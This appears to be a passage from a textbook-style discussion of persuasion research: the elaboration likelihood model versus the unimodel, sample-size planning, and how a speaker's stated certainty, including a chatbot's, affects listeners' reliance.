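Petty and his colleagues replied in 1987 that Stiff had misread the model. They wrote that many things besides involvement affect how much people think, that a variable can serve in several roles under specifiable conditions, and that the model allows people to process several channels of information at once. They also objected that some of the message factors in the meta-analysis could have worked by either route, and that its analysis of source factors used too small a sample, lacked statistical significance and may have put studies in the wrong categories.

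These objections weaken Stiff's evidence, but they also make the model harder to test. If people can process source and arguments together, then finding large effects of both in the same group doesn't count against the model. Petty's side would say that it never claimed otherwise. Stiff and Franklin Boster answered in the same year that a model this accommodating could explain any outcome after the fact. In effect, they accepted the corrected reading and based their objection on it, so the dispute shifted from whether the model was false to whether it could be shown to be false.

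The finding that credibility matters most at moderate involvement illustrates the difficulty, because the multiple-roles claim can explain it too. Moderately involved listeners may treat a credible source as a reason to listen more closely. If so, credibility should make strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive. If people instead take in the source along with everything else, as Stiff proposes, credibility should make both more persuasive. An experiment with strong and weak arguments could distinguish these explanations, but an average over many studies can't.

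### What other theories have to supply

Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken made a broader criticism in their 1993 textbook on attitudes. They valued the model as a framework that brought a scattered field together, but thought it described persuasion more than it explained it. It doesn't predict which of the many peripheral mechanisms will operate in a given case, or explain why a variable should take one role and not another. Chaiken had a rival theory to defend, though the criticism doesn't depend on it. Kitchen, Kerr and colleagues (2014), in *The elaboration likelihood model*, still questioned the model's descriptive nature and asked for a better explanation of how people move along the continuum.

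Petty and Wegener answered that the model describes which kinds of process operate at each level of thinking, while other theories predict what a particular variable will do within them. In the work on unexpected positions, for example, the model allowed for a source to affect how closely people scrutinize a message, but the prediction of whether scrutiny would rise or fall came from a separate assumption about trust.

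This leaves the model with predictions at the two ends of the continuum that are definite enough to be shown wrong. Among people who are barely thinking, a source shouldn't persuade by changing their view of the arguments. Among people who are thinking as hard as they can, it shouldn't persuade by making them think harder, and a feature they consider irrelevant should have little effect.

The reply requires conceding quite a lot about moderate levels of thinking. The model doesn't predict whether scrutiny will rise or fall there, and it doesn't specify how much thinking counts as moderate, so an investigator can move the boundary after an awkward result. When people are thinking hard, the model doesn't predict whether a variable will serve as an argument or bias their thinking unless the investigator also knows what the audience regards as relevant. A marketing manager deciding whether to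 hire the physician for the cereal advertisement would get most of her answer from the other theories.

Because the model relies on a borrowed theory to complete its predictions, a failed prediction could mean that either the model or the borrowed theory is wrong. This is common in science. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers suspected an unseen planet before they doubted Newton's theory. But they then had to find the planet, and a defender of the model who blames the borrowed theory likewise needs some independent evidence against it. Without that evidence, the defence is open to O'Keefe's complaint about argument quality, that any failure can be blamed on the materials.

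### The unimodel

Kruglanski and Thompson raised a different objection. In their rival theory, the unimodel, cues and arguments are the same kind of thing, namely evidence for a conclusion. In their example, an environmental specialist called Dr Smith says that freon destroys the ozone layer and should be banned. One listener believes that anything that thins the ozone layer should be banned, and concludes that freon should be. Another has no such belief but thinks that experts' opinions are valid, and reaches the same conclusion because Dr Smith is an expert. Both reason from an if-then belief and a fact that fits it. Kruglanski (2020), in *Appreciation and Override Processes in Attitude Change*, applies the same analysis to the judgment that a product is worth buying, starting from its ratio of quality to price.

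Kruglanski and Thompson compare cues and arguments to caplets and tablets of the same painkiller. A given caplet may contain a bigger dose than a given tablet, but if the doses are equal, the form shouldn't matter. For evidence, the "dose" includes its length, difficulty, relevance and position in the sequence.

They then argued that persuasion researchers had never made cues and arguments equally easy to process. They looked at thirteen prominent experiments from the two dual-process traditions, including the senior-exam experiment. In all thirteen, the cue seemed easier to process than the arguments. It came before the arguments in nine experiments and at the same time in the other four. So when uninvolved students followed the expert and ignored the arguments, they may have done so because his description was short and came first.

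To test this, Kruglanski and Thompson made the information about the source long. Students at the University of Maryland read a one-page résumé of a Mr David Whittaker, followed by his letter supporting senior exams. In the expert version of the résumé, he had published and lectured on university curricula, while in the other he had worked on physical education for schoolchildren. All the students read the same letter, which made four rather weak arguments and two strong ones.

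The first experiment varied whether the exams might come to the students' own university. In the second, all the students were told that the exams might come there, and half rehearsed a nine-digit number while they read. The third repeated the second but replaced the résumé with a two-sentence summary for half the students. The table gives average attitudes on a scale from −4 to +4.

| Experiment and condition | Non-expert | Expert | Difference |
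|---|---|---|---|
| 1: long résumé, low involvement | −0.01 | −0.54 | −0.53 |
| 1: long résumé, high involvement | −0.95 | 0.22 | +1.17 |
| 2: long résumé, distracted | 0.87 | 0.13 | −0.74 |
| 2: long résumé, not distracted | −0.74 | 0.71 | +1.45 |
| 3: long résumé, distracted | 0.65 | −0.43 | −1.08 |
| 3: long résumé, not distracted | −1.05 | 0.81 | +1.86 |
| 3: short summary, distracted | −0.78 | 1.08 | +1.86 |
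| 3: short summary, not distracted | −0.52 | 0.57 | +1.09 |

With a long résumé, expertise helped persuade only the students who were willing and able to read it, which is the reverse of the senior-exam result. With the short summary, expertise helped whether or not students were distracted.

The rows for distracted and uninvolved readers of the long résumé are odd, though. If those students failed to take in Whittaker's credentials, the difference should have been about zero, but the non-expert was more persuasive all three times, and in the third experiment the reversal was close to statistically reliable. Neither the unimodel nor the elaboration likelihood model predicts this reversal, which also inflates the interaction that Kruglanski and Thompson count as support. In the third experiment, distraction changed the effect of the long résumé by 2.94 points, but only 1.86 of that is the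 loss of the expert's advantage.

Their fourth experiment used arguments without a source. The 174 students read two one-sentence arguments and then six longer ones, and the researchers varied the quality of each set separately. When the exams were ten years away, strong brief arguments beat weak ones by 1.27 points, and the quality of the long ones made almost no difference (0.08). When the exams were a year away, the gap was 0.20 for the brief arguments and 1.61 for the long ones, so the brief arguments followed the pattern expected of cues.

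This last result matters for diagnosing roles, whichever theory one prefers. An investigator who measured scrutiny with only the brief arguments would have found a larger argument-quality effect among the students with nothing at stake and concluded that they were thinking harder. The difference in persuasion between strong and weak arguments is a sensible measure of scrutiny only if the arguments take some effort to evaluate.

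### Whether the two theories disagree

Petty, Christian Wheeler and George Bizer, one of fifteen sets of commentators on the unimodel in the same journal, argued that it had attacked a distinction the elaboration likelihood model doesn't make. Kruglanski and Thompson define cues as information outside the message arguments, so a résumé is a cue however people use it. In Petty and Cacioppo's terms, a student who studies a page of credentials and weighs them as a reason to support the exams is treating them as an argument. The multiple-roles claim therefore allows expertise to affect careful readers. It's also unsurprising that expertise had no effect on distracted readers, because they can't apply a rule about experts without noticing that the man is an expert.

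This is a fair reply about the definition. It is less satisfying as a defence against the charge of explaining any result after the fact, because Kruglanski and Thompson had predicted that lengthening the description would reverse the usual pattern, and the dual-process researchers had not looked for that reversal.

The thoughts students listed partly support each side. Thoughts about the arguments in Whittaker's letter did not account for the interactions between expertise and involvement or distraction, which is evidence against students having read those arguments in a biased way. Students' own new arguments and their general thoughts about the exams did account for the interactions. But a general thought such as "Having the exams is a good idea" is hardly different from the attitude it is supposed to explain, and students listed their thoughts after rating the exams. With the short summary,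 thoughts about the letter's arguments did account for the effect of expertise, as in Chaiken and Maheswaran's experiment with the answering machine.

Petty and his colleagues also defended the distinction between kinds of process. In a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, students read three or nine arguments. Those with little at stake agreed more when there were nine, even if the arguments were weak. Those with a lot at stake were, if anything, less convinced by nine weak arguments than by three. This suggests that the two groups used different processes. If the students with little at stake had been doing a smaller amount of what the others did, extra weak arguments should have made them slightly less convinced.

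The unimodel can also explain this. The careless reader may believe that a position with many arguments behind it is probably right, while the careful reader may believe that a position with bad arguments is probably wrong. Each applies an if-then belief to a fact, so both use the same process on different evidence.

By this point the theories are nearly the same, stated in different terms. Kruglanski and Thompson call the multiple-roles idea "thoroughly compatible" with the unimodel, and accept that one fact about a source can be relevant to several inferences or can motivate people to think. But they deny that a variable does something qualitatively different when it changes from a cue to an argument. They also concede that the dual-process models work very well when a brief cue comes before longer arguments. Their reply to the commentators, *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the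 message* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999), kept the single-process view.

The clearest remaining disagreement is about associations. In the elaboration likelihood model, the coastline photograph can make a casual viewer like a car without any belief that links scenery to cars. Kruglanski and Thompson admit that persuasion by association might limit the generality of their unimodel, but they doubt that it is separate from reasoning by rules. An experiment could pair a new product with pleasant pictures, establish that viewers don't regard the pictures as relevant, and see whether they like the product more anyway. If they did, a defender of the unimodel could still say that the viewers were unaware of a rule they held linking the pictures to the product. If its defenders can always add a hidden premise like this, the unimodel is no easier to refute than a theory whose defenders can always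 add another role.

Later work has refined the positions more than it has decided between them. For example, it has found that strong arguments persuade partly by making their author seem expert. Reimer, Mata and colleagues (2005), in *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion*, found in a study of a hundred students that perceived expertise accounted for about 30 per cent of the effect of argument strength on attitudes (the standardised coefficient fell from 0.54 to 0.38), although the description of the author had no detectable effect. In a later study, about vaccination for travellers to India, perceived expertise mediated the effect only for people who rated their own expertise as low.

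Kruglanski and Thompson had predicted that influence could run this way, from the arguments to the source, but Reimer and colleagues interpret their results with a two-stage version of the dual-process view, in which people apply the rule about experts after careful reading. If so, someone who finds that an author's credentials have no effect on careful readers can't conclude that they ignored his expertise, because they may have judged it for themselves from his arguments. *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion*, which compares the two theories on conceptual grounds, favors the elaboration likelihood model, mainly because distinguishing between processes helps us understand when and how attitudes change. That seems a good reason to keep the distinction in practice, but it isn't evidence that the processes differ.

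### Results that would count against the claim

Evidence would count against the multiple-roles claim if a variable's role did not change with the level of thinking as the claim predicts. An expert who persuades less than a non-expert, or who has no effect, does not refute it. The last column of the table gives the explanation that could excuse each failed prediction, which an investigator should rule out before collecting data.

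| Prediction | Result that would count against it | Excuse to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| When people think little, a trusted expert raises agreement about equally for strong and weak arguments | He raises it for strong arguments and lowers it for weak ones | They were thinking more than expected |
| A feature with no bearing on the merits loses influence as people think more | Its influence holds steady or grows, even with clear arguments | They thought it was relevant |
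| A source announced beforehand changes scrutiny mainly when nothing else has fixed it | It changes scrutiny just as much in people already thinking very little or very hard | The levels of thinking were wrongly set |
| A source biases careful readers through their thoughts about the claims | It changes their attitudes to an ambiguous message but not those thoughts, and they don't treat it as evidence | The thought listing was too crude |
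| Attitudes based on careful thinking outlast equally large changes based on a cue | Both fade at the same rate | The changes differed in size at the start |

The existing evidence for the last prediction is weaker than it looks. Kruglanski and Thompson point out that in a 1985 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker, the prestigious source always gave strong arguments and the less prestigious one gave weak arguments. The difference in attitudes lasted 10 to 14 days only among involved students. Since source and arguments changed together, we can't tell whether the lasting attitudes rested on the arguments or on carefully considered facts about the source.

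One bad result from the table wouldn't justify abandoning the claim, because manipulations sometimes fail. But if the same prediction failed on several topics, in samples large enough to detect the effect and with the level of thinking confirmed separately, it would be unreasonable to keep excusing the failures. These failures wouldn't refute the weak claim that variables sometimes change roles, but that claim is of little use for making predictions.

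### Fixing the prediction in advance

The best protection is to preregister the study, which means filing a dated public record of its predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. The prediction "expertise will interact with involvement" is too vague to test roles, because many different patterns would satisfy it. The record should state how much the audience is expected to think, how the investigator will check this, which role the variable will play, how agreement should change in every group, and what result would count as a failure.

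For the cereal advertisement, an investigator might predict that shoppers with a moderate interest in fibre will read more closely when a physician appears. She would first check with other shoppers what his presence suggests to them. She would then register the prediction that he will raise agreement with strong claims, lower it with weak ones and leave it practically unchanged with ambiguous ones. An unclear result wouldn't prove that agreement with the ambiguous claims stayed the same, so she should state the largest difference she would treat as negligible and collect enough data to rule out anything larger. She should also predict the direction of the effect in each group, because part of the significant three-way interaction in Kruglanski and Thompson's third experiment came from a reversal that nobody had predicted.

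Detecting a three-way interaction requires a large sample. Suppose the investigator compares eight groups of shoppers, who think at a moderate or high level and read strong or weak claims with or without the physician. At the moderate level, she expects the physician to raise agreement with strong claims by 0.5 standard deviations and lower agreement with weak ones by 0.5, so the gap widens by 1. At the high level, she expects no widening, because those shoppers are already reading closely. The three-way contrast, D, is the difference between these two changes, 1 − 0 = 1.

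For an 80 per cent chance of detecting D at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the number of people in each group is approximately

n = 8 × 7.85 / D²

The 8 is there because the contrast combines eight group averages, each with its own sampling error. The 7.85 comes from the chosen threshold and chance of detection. With D = 1, she needs 63 people in each group, or 504 in total. If the physician also widens the gap by 0.5 among the most careful shoppers, D falls to 0.5, and she needs 252 in each group, or 2,016 in total. Adding ambiguous claims would increase either total by half.

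Kruglanski and Thompson's third experiment had about 126 students, or 16 in each group. With groups of that size, D has to be about 2 for an experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If D were 1, the chance would be under 30 per cent. The interaction they found corresponds to a D of about 1.8, which may well be an overestimate, since small studies tend to reach significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect. Many of the classic experiments on source effects used groups of about this size. A published pattern may therefore fail to replicate, as one involving a source's certainty did in 2024, and anyone who wants to rely on one should first check whether it has been found in a larger sample.

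## Applying the roles to confidence stated by people

People who make a claim usually also reveal how sure they are of it. A witness says she is certain the car was blue, a doctor says a rash is probably an allergy, and a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. Stated certainty is the confidence a speaker expresses in her own claim, in words or numbers. In the elaboration likelihood model, it can play the same roles as expertise, but a speaker can increase it much more easily, for example by leaving out the word "probably".

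The usefulness of a speaker's certainty to a listener depends on calibration, the match between stated certainty and how often the claims are right. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days to which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. Listeners often can't tell how well calibrated a speaker is, and much of the research is about what they do in that situation.

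### "Confident people know"

When certainty acts as a cue, people apply the simple rule that confident people know what they are talking about. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic, and they usually cite the experiments in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) as evidence for it. College students compared two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and Wake Forest University (2001), announcing the research, reported that two thirds would rather have hired him.

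The students also thought that the overconfident adviser knew more, and the third experiment suggested that his confidence made them think he had been right more often. It is a mistake to infer accuracy from confidence in this way. Suppose two advisers each judge ten stocks, seven of which rise. One gives every stock a 70 per cent chance of rising and the other gives every stock 95 per cent, so both are right about the direction of seven stocks. A common way to score such forecasts is to average the squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting a rise as 1 and a fall as 0, so lower scores are better. The cautious adviser scores 0.21 and the bold one about 0.27, which makes the bold one the worse forecaster.

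It is less clear that certainty was a peripheral cue here. The advisers' forecasts were probabilities, so their confidence was much of the information students had to judge, and there were no separate arguments for students to neglect. The third experiment also suggested that students with a high need for cognition, who enjoy thinking, preferred the overconfident adviser more strongly, although a cue should influence them less. They may have wrongly inferred from his confidence that he was knowledgeable, which would make his confidence an argument in the model's terms.

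*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) came closer to isolating a shortcut. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs and earned lottery tickets for accuracy. After each guess, they saw an estimate from a fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could revise their own. Confident advisers were 95 per cent sure on average and unconfident ones 30 per cent. The researchers measured persuasion by how far participants moved towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

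In their second experiment, with 377 participants, one group never found out whether the adviser was right. This group moved 0.93 of the way towards a confident adviser and 0.60 of the way towards an unconfident one. Another group could spend a lottery ticket to learn how accurate the next piece of advice was. Those who never bought this feedback moved 0.83 of the way towards confident advisers and 0.42 towards unconfident ones, while those who bought it moved 0.67 and 0.68 of the way, respectively.

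So certainty influenced only the people who didn't check, as a cue should. But participants chose whether to buy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Sah and colleagues also point out that, without feedback, two accounts predict the same result. People may follow confident advisers by an effortless rule, or they may deliberately assume that advisers are well calibrated until they learn otherwise. Giving some participants a distracting task would help to distinguish these accounts.

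### Certainty as evidence

A speaker's certainty is good evidence for her claim if she is surer when she is right than when she is wrong. Suppose a witness says "I'm certain" about 80 per cent of the things she gets right and 20 per cent of the things she gets wrong. A listener who thought her claim had a 50 per cent chance of being true should raise that to 80 per cent when she says she is certain. If she says it 90 per cent of the time whether she is right or wrong, he should stay at 50 per cent.

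Some real certainty passes this test. Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that when the police run a line-up properly, witnesses who are highly confident in their first identification of a suspect are surprisingly accurate, and those with low confidence are prone to error. Their conclusion covers only first identifications under these conditions, so it gives a juror little reason to trust certainty that a witness first expresses at trial.

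Speakers with something to sell can have a motive to overstate their confidence. In Radzevick and Moore's experiments, reported in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, advisers were overconfident, their overconfidence helped them sell their advice, and competition between them increased it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) describe research suggesting that some advisers overstate their confidence deliberately because they believe it benefits them. Speakers have no such motive when they gain only if the listener chooses correctly, as in *The persuasive power of knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018), where pairs with shared financial interests conferred before choosing. A listener who is thinking carefully should therefore ask what the speaker stands to gain by sounding sure.

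He should also discount certainty that has proved wrong before. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people do this. In its second experiment, which *The Psychologist* describes, 103 participants judged two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible. The mistake was unrelated to the accident, but it showed that the confident witness could be sure and wrong.

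In a follow-up, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) had participants choose between two witnesses who contradicted each other. Whom the participants believed depended on whether a witness had been justified in her belief, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices.

Sah and colleagues found a similar reversal with their weight-guessing advisers. The 184 participants in their first experiment learned the correct weight after each of the first five photographs, and one group in the second experiment also received free feedback. The table shows average ratings of the adviser's credibility.

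| Experiment | What participants learned about the adviser | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | He was right every time | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| First | He was wrong every time | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| Second | He was right every time | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Second | He was wrong every time | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Second | Nothing | 3.54 | 3.20 |

Confidence raised an adviser's credibility slightly when people knew nothing about his record and lowered it when they had watched him fail. This is what we would expect if people weighed confidence as evidence, much as careful students gave a large opinion poll more weight than a small one. If people had simply assumed that confident advisers are knowledgeable, confidence would have helped the failed adviser too.

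However, the ratings don't match what people did. Among participants with free feedback, accurate advisers were more persuasive than inaccurate ones (0.84 against 0.54 in the first experiment), but confidence made no reliable difference. People rated a confident adviser who was always wrong as less credible than a hesitant one who was always wrong, but they didn't follow his advice detectably less. An investigator who only asks what the audience thinks of a speaker may therefore overestimate how much influence the speaker loses when an error is exposed.

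There is also some doubt about why confidence backfires. In a thesis on eyewitnesses, Lebensfeld started from evidence that learning about poor viewing conditions reduces people's belief in a highly confident witness more than in a moderately confident one. An experiment tested whether this happens because people judge the confident witness to be badly calibrated, but the results did not support that explanation. Listeners may instead decide that someone who is sure without good reason is careless or boastful, which would make her less credible even if they never estimate how often she is right.

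People also differ in what they infer from certainty before any error is revealed. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers, to measure how readily people question their first thought. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless something suggested that the outcome was close to certain.

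Certainty counted against the forecaster among reflective people, whereas it would have had little effect on them if it were only a cue. They were apparently judging whether anyone could be that sure about a share price or a football match. This is somewhat at odds with Price and Stone's tentative evidence that people who enjoy thinking like the overconfident adviser more. But enjoying thinking and questioning one's first answer are different traits, and the second may matter more here.

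Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters who varied their confidence from one prediction to the next seemed more expert, sometimes even when their average confidence was lower. That makes sense if people treat certainty as evidence, because an adviser who is 90 per cent sure of everything doesn't help clients decide which predictions to rely on.

### Certainty and vague reasons

Certainty could also bias how people interpret the reasons given with it. Suppose a surveyor reports "some movement in the rear wall" of a house. If he has just said he is confident the house is sound, a buyer may assume the movement is old and harmless. If he sounded doubtful, she might take the same words as a warning. The ambiguous description of the answering machine allowed the same kind of bias.

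The nearest evidence concerns the opposite effect, that of stated reasons on how confident a person seems. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Contextual information influences lineup identification statements* summarises experiments in which people read what a witness had said when choosing someone from a line-up. If the witness justified her choice by a facial feature that other members of the line-up shared, readers rated her as less confident than if she had given no justification. Citing a feature unique to the person she chose did not have this effect. In a second experiment, readers mixed up how confident the witness was with how accurate she was likely to be, even though the researchers had asked them to rate the two separately.

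If a poor reason affects how certain readers think a person is, the person's certainty may well affect what they think of a reason, but the first effect doesn't prove the second. To find out, an investigator could give careful readers the surveyor's vague sentence with either a confident or a doubtful opening and ask what they think the movement means. Putting the surveyor's verdict last for some readers would help to distinguish bias from evidence, as revealing a source late does.

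The line-up result also complicates mediation tests. Researchers often ask participants to rate how confident a speaker seemed, then check whether the ratings account for the speaker's effect on attitudes. If the ratings partly reflect how good the speaker's reasons were, they will appear to explain an effect that the reasons caused.

### A reason to stop checking, or to look closer

Sah and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence that an adviser's confidence makes people check less. Among participants with an unconfident adviser, 53 per cent paid at least once to learn how accurate he was, compared with 35 per cent of those with a confident one. Out of five opportunities, the first group bought this feedback 1.58 times on average and the second group 0.63 times. The adviser's accuracy did not affect how often they bought it.

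These advisers gave no arguments, and checking a track record isn't the same as scrutinising arguments. The result still resembles Priester and Petty's finding that people examine an honest speaker's arguments less closely, since in both cases the speaker gives the audience an apparent reason not to check. It also makes Tenney's findings about witnesses less reassuring, because although overconfidence backfires when errors come to light, it seems to make people less likely to look for them.

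Certainty might have the opposite effect when it is surprising. In *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) reasoned that people expect experts to be sure and non-experts to be tentative, so a speaker who breaks this expectation should surprise readers and draw them into the message. In three experiments, with 105, 68 and 140 students, they varied the source's expertise and how certain the source sounded. The message in the second experiment, for example, was a restaurant recommendation. As predicted, non-experts gained interest and influence when they expressed certainty, while experts did so when they expressed uncertainty.

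The third experiment matters most for the amount-of-thinking role because it also varied the quality of the arguments. Argument quality affected attitudes more when the source's expertise and certainty didn't match, which suggests that people read more closely, as in the tuition experiment.

These experiments were small for such complicated predictions. If the 68 students in the second experiment were split evenly into four groups, the observed effect of certainty had to differ between experts and non-experts by about 1 standard deviation to be statistically significant. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, the true difference had to be nearly 1.4 standard deviations. In the third experiment, with 140 students, the same chance required the true gap between strong and weak arguments to be about 0.95 standard deviations wider for mismatched sources than for matched ones.

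Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024) repeated the second experiment with 1,018 people in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*. The study was a Registered Report, which means a journal reviews and accepts the plan before the researchers collect any data. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more persuasive the recommendation was when the source expressed certainty.

| Source | Prediction from 2010 | Result in 2024 | Interval |
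|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | Certainty helps | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.34 |
| Expert | Certainty hurts | 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.52 |
| Both together | Depends on expertise | 0.18 | 0.01 to 0.36 |

The interaction between expertise and certainty explained practically none of the variation in attitudes (partial eta squared 0.00, with an interval up to 0.02). Certainty helped the expert slightly more than the other source, contrary to the prediction. In an extended analysis that accounted for the reason the source gave for being sure or unsure, Løhre and colleagues found that certainty had a general benefit of 0.25. Neither that reason nor the reader's need for closure (a wish for definite answers) changed the effect of certainty as they had predicted.

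The widths of the intervals suggest that only about 500 of the 1,018 people were in the groups that matched the original experiment. That is still enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations between the effects of certainty for the two sources. The original experiment could have detected only a much larger difference.

This is good evidence against the specific claim that hesitant experts and confident novices recommend restaurants more persuasively. It leaves little support for coaching experts to sound unsure in order to persuade readers. It also weakens the broader idea that a mismatch engages people, because the second experiment was one of the three that supported that idea.

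The replication did not repeat the third experiment, so it did not test whether a mismatch widens the gap between strong and weak arguments. If a review mixes good and bad points, readers might look more closely at it when the expert is hesitant, yet like the restaurant no better. The hypothesis could therefore still be correct, but it needs direct evidence, and a sample of 140 students provides little. A new test would need about 500 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap that is 0.5 standard deviations wider for mismatched sources. Researchers should also check that the mismatch surprises participants.

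The multiple-roles claim itself survives the failed replication, which counts mainly against the added assumption that a mismatch surprises people into thinking more.

Løhre and colleagues describe the general benefit of certainty as support for the confidence heuristic, but a rise in agreement alone doesn't show that confidence acted as a cue. The benefit is also small. With an effect of 0.18, a randomly chosen reader of the confident review would like the restaurant more than a randomly chosen reader of the unsure review about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

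### Which hedges weaken a claim

Most speakers express doubt through hedges, such as "might", "probably" and "I think". Earlier researchers disagreed about whether hedges reduce persuasion. In *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, Oba and Berger suggest that this is because studies had lumped different hedges together, sometimes putting "probably" and "possibly" in the same message. They propose that a hedge's effect depends on how likely it makes the claim sound and on whether the speaker presents the claim as her own view by saying "I", "me" or "my".

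In two of their experiments, each with 111 people, participants chose which of two articles to read. The first article would take longer to read for the same pay, but a supposed earlier participant had recommended it. Only the wording of the recommendation varied.

| Experiment | Recommendation | Chose the recommended article |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "This will be a great article" | 63% |
| Likelihood | "I believe this will be a great article" | 63% |
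| Likelihood | "I guess this will be a great article" | 20% |
| Perspective | "This will be a great article" | 68% |
| Perspective | "Looks to me like this will be a great article" | 63% |
| Perspective | "Looks like this will be a great article" | 44% |

"I guess" clearly weakened the recommendation, and "looks like" weakened it somewhat. "I believe" and "looks to me like" did not detectably weaken it. But with about 37 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a drop of 10 or 15 percentage points, so they don't show that these two hedges are harmless. The difference between "looks to me like" and "looks like" was also only suggestive when the two were compared directly (p = 0.10).

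A larger experiment, with 400 people, gives better evidence for both features. Participants read a one-sentence opinion about a product such as a blender or a lawn mower and rated it on a 7-point scale. Ratings averaged 4.91 with hedges that made the claim sound more likely ("arguably", "I'd argue") and 4.25 with "it feels like" and "it feels to me like". They averaged 4.86 for personal versions and 4.38 for impersonal ones. Adding "to me" helped even though it limits the claim to one person's opinion. Oba and Berger argue that speakers seem more confident in a claim when they present it as their own view, and ratings of the speaker's confidence did account for the effect statistically.

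Their last two experiments varied who was speaking. When a trusted mechanic gave an opinion on a used car, "almost certainly, this car is in good shape" was more persuasive than "it feels like this car is in good shape" (4.88 versus 4.53). When the speaker knew little about cars, the wording made no difference (3.64 versus 3.68). An experienced waiter gained 0.84 points by saying "I feel like this is an excellent choice" instead of "it feels like", while a new waiter gained only 0.33.

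Wording that suggested confidence thus helped knowledgeable speakers more, whereas Karmarkar and Tormala's hypothesis predicts that experts gain by sounding unsure. Løhre and colleagues' estimates point in the same direction as Oba and Berger's result, but could be due to chance. The pattern fits the argument role fairly well, because a speaker's certainty about the state of a car is relevant only if the speaker knows about cars, as a mechanic does. But a shortcut could produce the same pattern, if people's rule is that confident experts know the answer. Varying how hard people were thinking would help to distinguish the two explanations, but Oba and Berger didn't do this.

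Participants in these experiments also had almost nothing to scrutinise, since each recommendation was a single sentence with no reasons. A hedge in a long argument might have further effects. For example, "possibly" next to a weak reason could draw attention to the weakness, or it could make the writer seem honest enough for readers to stop checking the reasons.

Numbers are less vague than hedges, but people also respond to them differently. Strueder and Windschitl describe research in which people hear from two advisers. People more often judge an event to be likelier than either adviser suggested when both call it "rather likely" than when both say "70 per cent". Studies comparing confident and hesitant speakers should therefore use either words or numbers throughout, because switching between them could change people's judgments even if the speakers were equally sure.

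## What studies of AI systems show about stated certainty

People increasingly get claims from AI systems. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. A chatbot may begin an answer with "I'm not sure, but" or "It's definitely", although it usually answers without saying how certain it is. Some studies look at users, who must decide whether to rely on an answer, and others look at raters, who score answers so that a developer can compare or train models. A user who accepts a wrong answer may be harmed by it, whereas a rater usually gets the same fee either way, so findings about one group may not apply to the other.

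### Relying on a phrase alone

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how users respond to an AI's wording by hiding its answers. Each participant saw hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". The participant chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. Forty-five bilingual people took part for each of French, German and Japanese, and each judged 30 replies in that language and 30 in English. Most of the openings came from real model output and expressed weak, moderate or strong certainty. A few were plain, such as "The answer is...".

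| Language | People relied on strongly worded replies | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

The last column is a rough estimate of how often people would accept a confident error. The error and reliance rates come from different questions, since the researchers measured errors on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and prompted it to express certainty or doubt in every answer. Newer models make fewer errors on exams of this kind, so the error rates have probably become outdated faster than the reliance rates.

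Participants also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers routinely hedge more, so a hedge in Japanese is weaker evidence that the speaker is doubtful. If participants discounted the hedges for that reason, they were treating certainty as evidence and judging how informative it was. But they may just have learned a different shortcut for each language.

This design rules out two of the roles, because people with no answer to read can't scrutinise it more closely or interpret it more generously. It can't show whether stated certainty acted as a cue or as an argument, because the study didn't vary how hard people thought. It also doesn't measure accuracy, and it counts believing a reply and not bothering to check it as the same choice.

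Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues had used the same trivia questions in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). People relied on answers with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 per cent of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52 per cent, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68 per cent and "I am certain it's" 96 per cent. All the figures are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large for chance to explain.

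Rathi and colleagues report that people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones. People therefore respond to a plain answer much as they do to a confident one, so an experiment that compares hedged answers with plain ones is in effect comparing doubt with certainty.

### When people can read an explanation

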